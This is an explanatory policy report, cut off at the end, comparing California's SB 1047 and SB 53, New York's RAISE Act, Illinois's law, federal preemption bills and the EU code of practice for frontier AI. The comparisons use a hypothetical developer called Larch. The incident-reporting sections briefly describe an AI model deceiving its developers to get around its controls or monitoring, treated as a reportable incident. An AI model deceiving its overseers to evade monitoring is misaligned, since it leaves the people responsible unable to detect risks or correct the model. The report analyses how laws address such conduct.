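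### Who supported the bill

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, also backed it. So did Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI and accused it of racing recklessly. He told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had given an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that internal rules required. He believed the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

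Kokotajlo's account bears on the main argument for a law, that companies may break their own promises under commercial pressure. Wiener made a similar point in hearings, saying nobody knew who would run these companies in five years. The Markup found that large developers wrote little in their letters about the bill's whistleblower protections.

Other experts opposed the bill, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. The AI researcher Andrew Ng told Fortune (2024) that sensible proposals for regulating AI existed but SB 1047 was not one of them. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, also opposed it. After legislators amended the bill in August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems".

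Critics often said the bill would protect the largest developers from competition. Transformer replied that not one big technology company had publicly supported it. That makes it hard to believe the big companies were behind the bill, but the critics could still be right about its effect on competition, since a company can dislike a law that hurts its rivals more.

### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic took the most detailed position of any developer. In a letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July 2024, it offered to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it proposed (Anthropic, 2024).

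Anthropic objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a developer over the quality of its precautions even if nothing had gone wrong. It thought the field was too young for this. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety framework, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic thought state officials who had never built frontier models might well choose the wrong tests and lock the industry into them.

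Anthropic wanted the law to work by deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but they would decide what it contained. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if a customer, such as a terrorist, had used the model to cause it. Anthropic accepted that nobody would blame a laptop maker for an attack planned on a laptop, but argued that AI is different because a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

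A company cannot pay more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a gamble that could bankrupt it anyway. The threat also works only on executives who believe that a catastrophe is possible. Anthropic acknowledged this and presented it as an advantage, because sceptics could ignore the risk at their own peril.

The table compares its main requests with the bill that passed in August.

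| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another agency and a new board took over some of its powers |
| Limit enforcement before any harm to dishonesty, missing protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly met: the largest penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but courts could still order compliance |
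| Consider the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | Added |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing of computing and models | Removed |
| Stop courts from ordering the deletion of a model | The final list of remedies did not mention deletion |
| Set a higher bar for fine-tuned models: $10 million or a tenth of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly met: the bill used $10 million |
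| Remove the customer checks for cloud companies | Kept |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | 72 hours kept |
| Exclude contractors from the whistleblower rules | Contractors kept |
| Remove the catch-all category of harm | Kept |

Wiener said he believed he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Anthropic was more cautious in a letter to Newsom on 21 August, the day OpenAI wrote to Wiener. It placed the new text "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and thought the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it was not certain and never asked Newsom to sign (Anthropic, 2024).

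Anthropic thought the bill's greatest benefit was requiring developers to adopt safety protocols and be truthful about them, because nothing then stopped a company from misdescribing its tests. It worried that auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and that the attorney general could sue before any harm had occurred. But it called the cost of compliance "feasible" for companies like itself. This is useful evidence about the burden because the bill would have regulated Anthropic, though Anthropic already had a safety framework and so had less new work to do than a rival without one.

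Anthropic also responded in the letter to OpenAI's argument about federal law. It agreed that the federal government might in theory be best placed to deal with national security risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also rejected OpenAI's central claim, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

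Newsom's first objection was that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. This is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but an odd reason for a veto. If small models are dangerous too, a legislature can extend the law to them later, and a law on large models reduces part of the risk in the meantime. SB 53, which he signed, also leaves out smaller models.

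He also complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards to even "the most basic functions", whether or not a model made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Larch would have owed the same duties if its customers only used its model to summarise email. But a general-purpose model that can summarise email may also be able to help somebody grow a pathogen, and Larch cannot know in advance who will ask for that help. The duties in SB 53 do not depend on how a model is used either.

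Newsom's third reason, that a law should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and where they are heading, is more convincing. Under SB 1047, judges would have had to decide what counted as reasonable care while the leading companies were still working out their methods. Meta and Anthropic had made roughly this point. SB 53 avoids the problem by holding each developer to its own written framework.

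Newsom did not criticise the shutdown duty, the audits, the customer checks or the penalties, yet SB 53 contains none of them in the same form. He was clearly concerned about the cost to California's economy. He opened his veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and in the spring he had warned that overregulation could put California in "a perilous position", The Markup reported. His message does not show how far the lobbying swayed him. CalChamber (2024) thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. The bill's co-sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto "a setback for responsible AI development" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

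### From the expert report to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state decide what to do next, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the work with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the final report on 17 June.

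In their report, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill. They wrote that outsiders know too little about how developers obtain data, manage risks and test models before release. They proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would publish information about their safety practices, and independent evaluators and protected whistleblowers would help others check it. A system for reporting adverse events, similar to those for faulty medicines or aircraft, would show what went wrong after release.

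The report also addressed the complaint that catastrophic harms were only theoretical. Bommasani and colleagues argued that good policy can draw on evidence from modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, as well as from harms that have already happened. Otherwise a government could not regulate a new kind of disaster until it had suffered one. Where evidence is scarce, they favoured rules that produce more of it.

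Wiener built SB 53 around these ideas and cited the report in support of the bill. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the law adopts key elements of the report. However, the law does not require the outside evaluation that the report emphasized. Legislators added an audit requirement to the bill in July 2025 but dropped it before the final vote, according to CSIS.

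The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Before Newsom signed the bill, Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reported that analysts expected it to fare better with him because it replaced engineering requirements with disclosure and closely matched "the blueprint he sought".

### The two texts compared

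| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million; cloud companies; auditors | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Narrowed to developers |
| When duties begin | Before training | Mostly by release | Weakened |
| Safety framework | Public, and good enough to meet a standard of reasonable care | Public, with the developer's own thresholds | Weakened |
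| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | Dropped |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to carry one out | No duty | Dropped |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Disclose any use of outside evaluators | Weakened |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Longer, except in emergencies |
| Risks from internal use | Test before use | Send the state regular confidential summaries | Replaced |
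| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees | Narrowed |
| Misleading safety claims | Banned | Banned, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | Kept, with an exception |
| Incident reports from the public | No channel | State must provide one | Added |
| CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster | Included | Included | Kept |
| Maximum penalty | 10 or 30 per cent of training compute cost, if there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | Lower, but applies more widely |

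SB 53 narrowed the list of reportable incidents and relaxed the deadline for reporting them. Suppose thieves copied the weights of Larch's model on 1 March, and Larch found out the next morning. Under SB 1047, Larch would have had until 5 March to report the theft if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). If nobody has been hurt, Larch need not report the theft under that heading. SB 53 is stricter about deception. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around its controls if this increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is injured.

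SB 53's penalties are also much lower. Because SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, its maximum penalty for a first serious violation would always have exceeded $10 million. SB 53 caps each violation at $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. This is hard to reconcile with Newsom's call for severe consequences. But as McGuireWoods (2025) explains, the attorney general can seek penalties from a company that fails to publish a report or misleads the public about its framework, even if no one has been hurt. SB 53 is therefore easier to enforce against ordinary paperwork violations than SB 1047 would have been.

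SB 53 is also closer to Anthropic's July 2024 letter than SB 1047 was. It has the 15-day deadline Anthropic asked for, leaves out cloud companies and contractors, and concentrates on publication and honesty. But it omits what Anthropic considered the core of its proposal, which was to make a developer share liability when a poor protocol contributes to a catastrophe. In August 2024 Anthropic had warned that, with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little beyond public disapproval. SB 53 partly addresses this by penalising large developers that break their own frameworks, though a vague framework contains fewer commitments to break.

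### Who backed SB 53 and who opposed it

Two of SB 53's three sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed TechEquity Action, Secure AI Future and Common Sense Media among SB 53's supporters. Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 that September.

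The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it, a softer position than the year before, when they demanded a veto.

During its last weeks in the legislature, the already mild bill changed considerably in developers' favour. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the last amendments, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, added the good-faith exception for misleading statements, and simplified the report for developers with less than $500 million in revenue. They also made risk assessments for models that companies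 use internally confidential and barred cities and counties from writing their own frontier AI rules.

### The first year in force

Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, anyone has been able to check part of a company's compliance by reading the documents it must publish. Besides the risk summaries, release reports list the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, according to the National Law Review, and large developers say what role any outside evaluators played. A reader can compare what Larch promised in its framework with what it reported at release. If they differ, the reader can complain publicly or write to the attorney general, but only the attorney general can bring a case.

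Incidents are much harder to follow because the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, once a year, starting in 2027. In December 2026 the public had no official count of the first year's incidents. The totals may show that incidents are becoming more common, but they will not show whose models were involved.

The public cannot see the summaries of risks from internal use. If one is misleading, an employee is the most likely person to notice. According to the California Legislature's summary, SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A contractor who ran the same tests would not have that protection.

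## Why did industry groups ask for one federal law in place of state rules?

New York and Illinois enacted their own frontier safety laws within ten months of California's SB 53. Many companies and trade groups wanted Congress to replace all such state laws with a single federal law. OpenAI had made this case in 2024, when it warned that SB 1047 would add to a patchwork of state laws.

Industry groups made two arguments against a patchwork of state rules. The first was that following fifty sets of rules costs more than following one, because a company needs lawyers to study each set and staff to file different reports on different dates. The second was that the strictest state ends up setting the rules for the whole country, because a developer usually offers the same model nationwide, even though people in the other 49 states can't vote for that state's legislators.

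President Trump relied on the cost claim in a December 2025 order against state AI laws. He warned in the order that 50 different state regimes would be especially hard on start-ups, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal AI law would help consumers and industry only if it overrode state laws. He thought experience with earlier digital technologies had shown a patchwork of state laws to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

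The two claims are in tension. If Larch follows the strictest state's law everywhere, it has one set of rules, though perhaps not one it would have chosen. It needs several only if the laws conflict or each requires something the others do not.

Consumer Federation of America (2025) used a count of state AI laws to dispute the argument that companies face a patchwork of state rules. It found that states had signed 219 AI bills into law in 2025, about a fifth of those under consideration, which is still a lot for one year. But the federation published its count on 18 September, eleven days before Newsom signed the country's first frontier safety law, so none of the 219 was a law of that kind. The free-market R Street Institute's list of what it considers the ten worst state AI policies shows how varied these policies are. It includes New York's RAISE Act, Nevada's limits on AI in mental health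 care and California's rules on identifying AI-generated content. A company that builds chatbots for clinics may well face a patchwork, but whether OpenAI or Anthropic does depends on how much the frontier safety laws differ.

### How the RAISE Act came to resemble California's law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025). That version was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. According to the National Law Review, it barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of damage. An earlier State Senate draft had also required a yearly outside audit and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers.

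The AI Alliance, an open-source group, objected that no developer can foresee every harmful use of its product. It predicted that companies would withhold advanced models from New York and that a "compliance bureaucracy" would distract them from their existing safety work, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Nobody can test the first prediction, because the ban on risky releases never took effect.

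Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling back the RAISE Act after the technology industry lobbied her, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). Her opening offer replaced the whole text with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53 (City & State, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). The legislature's negotiators at first refused. Hochul then signed the original bill on 19 December, and legislators agreed to rewrite it the next year. In her signing memorandum, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

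| Subject | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the fullest duties | Developers that spend heavily on computing | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
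| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Opponents of the original bill got its release ban removed and its maximum penalties cut by 90%. The threshold also changed to one based on revenue, and an AI company can raise billions from investors before it sells much. City & State pointed out that the original test would have covered such companies, as well as Chinese developers with lower revenues. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended text, requires only a basic report at release and incident reports from them. It also narrows the list of incidents. The earlier Senate draft covered any theft of a model's weights that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, while the amended law, like SB 53, covers a theft only if it results in death or injury.

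Legislators won some changes to Hochul's first offer. They restored the 72-hour deadline, required developers to describe their safety measures "in detail", and created an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. State senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's two sponsors, said that technology and venture capital firms had tried "to literally write their own AI safety laws for us". Ha reported that OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law while asking for a federal one.

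### Illinois and "reverse federalism"

Illinois legislators started from the same template and added the yearly outside audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. OpenAI endorsed this shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard. It called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that enough states adopt the same rule for companies to follow it everywhere, without Congress setting one.

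In 2024, OpenAI told Wiener that frontier safety was a job for the federal government, partly because it objected to differences between state laws. Its support for SB 315 looks like a reversal but is consistent with that objection, since a third law with mostly the same wording adds few differences. Two years had also passed without a federal law. A company that expects states to legislate anyway has good reason to want their laws to match, even if it would still prefer a federal one.

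OpenAI and Anthropic both backed Illinois's SB 315 with its audit requirement, though Chamber of Progress did not. The two companies' support is some evidence against a common fear among safety groups that companies would accept state laws only if those laws copied the weakest one.

State legislators seem to accept the patchwork argument when it applies to local rules. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois made regulating frontier models an exclusive state power, so Chicago cannot write its own rules. California also bars local rules. New York's law has no provision on them.

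### What a developer has to do three times

In October 2026, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published *Regulating the Frontier*, a long comparison of the three laws. It groups them as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Although the institute is usually wary of regulation, Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

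Suppose Larch already complies with SB 53 and must now also comply in New York and Illinois. Most of its work would carry over. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026), a clause-by-clause chart, shows that the two states define catastrophic risk identically and require nearly the same contents in a safety framework. Larch can publish one framework, and one report when it releases a model. It would have to send its regular summary of risks from internal use to a second office, and there are few other differences.

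| State | What Larch must do beyond SB 53 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days | Gluck |
| New York | File a statement of its owners, offices and contacts, and renew it at least every two years | New York State Senate |
| New York | Pay a share of what the state spends on running the law | New York State Senate |
| Illinois | Hire an independent auditor every year | Davis Wright Tremaine |

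A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement, which makes the filing a little like a licence. But the office has no power to refuse a release on safety grounds, and the statement contains nothing about the model. Larch lists who owns at least 5 per cent of the company, where its offices are and whom officials should call. It pays up to $1,000 a day if it fails to file.

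The incident deadlines differ by more than twelve days in practice. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If Larch's engineers have good reason on 2 March to think that a model has deceived them to get around its monitoring, and they confirm this on 12 March, New York wants a report by 5 March and California by 27 March. (Both want one within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.)

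Larch could satisfy both states by reporting on 5 March. None of the extra duties in the table prevents a developer from complying with SB 53, so the three laws' duties accumulate but don't conflict. Whistleblower rules also differ less than some summaries suggest. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates as an Illinois addition to California's approach, but Gluck's chart lists both features under SB 53. Illinois employees can also use a hotline run by the state's attorney general. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

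The cost claim is therefore weak for these three laws. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg calls the cost of following them "a rounding error" for the companies concerned. The claim about the strictest state is stronger. Larch has one safety framework, so an Illinois auditor who checks whether Larch has followed it is also checking the framework Larch uses in California and Texas. New York's deadline will probably become the internal deadline at every large company. Industry groups can fairly object that two legislatures set these requirements for the whole country, though people who want stricter rules will see that as a benefit.

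The laws could still diverge. New York's office can adopt further reporting requirements without going back to the legislature, while California's agencies can only recommend changes to its definitions. Auditing rules are also likely to differ. In 2026 California created a registry of AI auditors and prohibited unregistered firms from offering AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia told a legislative commission to study licensing auditors. An auditor might eventually need approval in several states to examine one company. More states may also pass similar laws, and CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also rely on published safety frameworks. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills after SB 1047 put more weight on transparency and less on liability, which has so far kept them similar.

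States can limit duplication without having their laws overruled. All three laws allow a state agency to accept a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict as its own (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). A developer can then choose to follow the federal rule, and breaking it counts as breaking state law. California and New York offer this option only for incident reports, while Illinois also offers it for safety frameworks and audits. States could also share incident reports with each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York send the reports it receives to officials elsewhere through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

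### The moratorium and the executive order

The first serious attempt at preemption would have given companies no federal rule to follow. In 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into H.R. 1, the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act". Frazier and Thierer (2025), who supported the moratorium, write in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that it would have stopped cities and counties as well as states from enforcing such laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

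Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that much of the debate had confused ordinary preemption with the moratorium. Ordinary preemption replaces state rules with a federal rule, while the moratorium would have removed most state AI laws without replacing them. The paper concluded that Congress probably did not need to preempt everything yet, and suggested starting with national security risks, where federal responsibility is clearest. It described transparency rules as another candidate, but added that states might usefully experiment with them for a while.

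A second attempt in Congress failed too, and on 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state's law by order. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes how Trump instead threatened states with Justice Department lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

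GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but notes that it did not stop the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. By June 2026 states had increased their regulation of AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* warns that the federal government might still challenge some state laws in court under the order, and that it is unclear whether the clauses accepting federal rules would protect them.

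In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would preempt state laws. According to *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026), it criticised "woke" laws in Democratic states and counted the RAISE Act among them. The label is odd for a law about weapons, cyberattacks and runaway models. Hayden's report disputes the claim that state laws form a patchwork. It was published by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, so opposition to preemption was not confined to Democrats.

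### The House offers a bargain

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which finally offered a federal safety requirement in exchange for preemption. It would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, as ArcaMax reported, making the main duty in the state laws a federal one. For three years, states could not have enforced laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also covered voluntary federal testing of models and disclosure of layoffs caused by AI.

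*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that groups representing industry, labour and civil society all opposed the draft. Industry groups had asked for one national rule for years, so their opposition suggests that they cared about what the rule contained as well as having a single rule.

Safety groups objected mainly to giving up state rules in exchange for a federal law. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," said Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause was so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good.

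The descriptions of the clause as focused on model development and as sweeping can both be accurate. A ban on state laws about developing models would leave many other AI laws alone, but it could block nearly all of a state's frontier safety law. If Congress had enacted the draft on 1 January 2027 and the clause covered SB 315, Illinois could not have enforced its audits until 2030, two years late. Most of the models that the state laws were written for would also be obsolete before the three-year ban ended and states could legislate again.

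*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that a disclosure law gives the public little recourse against a company whose published policy is weak. The group, which campaigns for AI safeguards, therefore wanted any federal law to require reasonable protections and to let agencies set binding standards. Even if SB 53 is a sensible first law for one state, it may be too weak to serve as the upper limit for every state.

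Obernolte and Trahan then separated the frontier safety provisions from the rest of their draft. On 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the draft, they and four other sponsors from both parties introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) bases federal oversight on Congress's power over interstate and foreign commerce. Andreessen Horowitz had appealed to the same principle when it argued that California could not regulate developers elsewhere.

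Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes private verification of AI developers. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he praised the FRONTIER Act for creating "a competitive market of independent verifiers". He argued that legislators who try to write perfect, fixed rules will fall behind the technology. But competition could also reward the most lenient verifiers, since developers who choose their own may prefer an easy one, so someone would need to hold the verifiers to account.

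House committees approved 11 AI bills during the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The Senate talks

Senators were meanwhile discussing a much stronger bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that members of both parties might introduce it as early as the following week. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

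The draft Senate bill would have created a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also have overridden state AI laws, giving the companies the single set of rules they wanted. But it would have let the federal government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, a power no state had given its officials. The developer could have challenged that decision in federal court.

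The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. This matters to a company like Larch because it can estimate the result before committing to a release date if it chooses the tests, but may learn of a problem only weeks before the launch if officials choose them.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described Kennedy's plan, Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Senators did not expect any of the three to advance.

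On 16 September a coalition of safety, consumer and family groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal "floor" that states could exceed. They did not want Congress to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". A floor would resolve few of the industry's complaints about differing state rules, since a developer would still have to check whether each state had added anything.

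The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two parties had not agreed on a bill and that his committee could not take one up before the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Also on 29 September, opponents blocked a separate bill on 45 days of access to models.

Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim argued that the bill might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were, and that passing it could prevent stronger rules later. He is a critic assessing a discussion draft, but if he is right, the draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2024 warning that transparency alone would let companies get away with very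 weak safety practices.

### Money in the midterm elections

Companies and their critics also tried to influence who would write the law. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to push for a national framework in place of state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state Assembly, who was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

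These sums are early commitments and do not show what either side had spent by November. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer judged afterwards that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few races. A group that backs likely winners will have a good record whether or not its money changed any votes, so the results are better evidence of which side will have allies in the new Congress than of what the spending achieved. Hashim and colleagues expect spending on AI in the 2028 campaign to be far higher than in the midterms.

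In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) wrote that many new members of Congress wanted strict regulation but President Trump could veto it, and hoped this would push both sides to compromise on a light-touch law.

### Three bills that leave stronger state laws alone

Three bills were under consideration in early December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three include the power to block a release, but none would preempt stronger state laws, as Hashim and colleagues point out. Six months earlier, a much milder House draft had included three years of preemption.

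The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities, or how much the developer put into building them, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would begin only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

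Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, like the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organisations. Only the SAFE AI Act had sponsors from both parties, but it was still a discussion draft. Obernolte had not sponsored the revised FRONTIER Act, though he was still discussing it with Trahan. Any bill that Congress had not passed by early January would lapse when the new Congress met.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI publicly called that week for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Almost any of these bills could fit that description, so it is unclear from their statement which ones OpenAI would accept or whether it would insist on preemption.

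A federal law without preemption might give developers much of the uniformity they had asked for. If Congress passed standards at least as strict as those of Illinois, the state could accept them in place of its own framework and audit rules, and Larch could follow one set of requirements for both governments. But Illinois officials would have to agree that the federal rules were strict enough, and they could later change their minds, whereas preemption would take that decision away from them.

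## How did companies respond to reporting rules in Europe and to proposals in Britain?

American developers spent years asking Congress for a single set of national rules, but they objected to much of the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024 to set common rules for its 27 member countries. Britain has no comparable law. Its government tests frontier models only when their developers agree, and in December 2026 it was resisting pressure to make the testing compulsory.

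### What the EU asks of the largest models

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Every developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has this risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by red-teaming, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

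The Act covers all this in a few sentences, so the Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to write a code of practice with the details. Signing the code gives companies a recognised way to show that they are obeying the Act. Those that refuse have the same legal duties but must find their own way to prove compliance.

The final code, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. As a signatory, Larch would have to write a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and send the AI Office an unredacted copy. It would also have to send the office a model report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and giving detailed test results. The report would be due on the day the model was released, but Larch could take up to 15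 more working days if it had acted in good faith and sent an interim version.

No official has to approve the report before Larch releases the model. But the Commission can later order Larch to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The American state laws give no official that power.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health. If thieves copied Larch's weights on 1 March and Larch found out on 2 March, it would have to tell the AI Office by 7 March, even if nobody had been hurt. California's SB 53 would not require a report of the theft unless someone had been hurt.

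### What companies got changed

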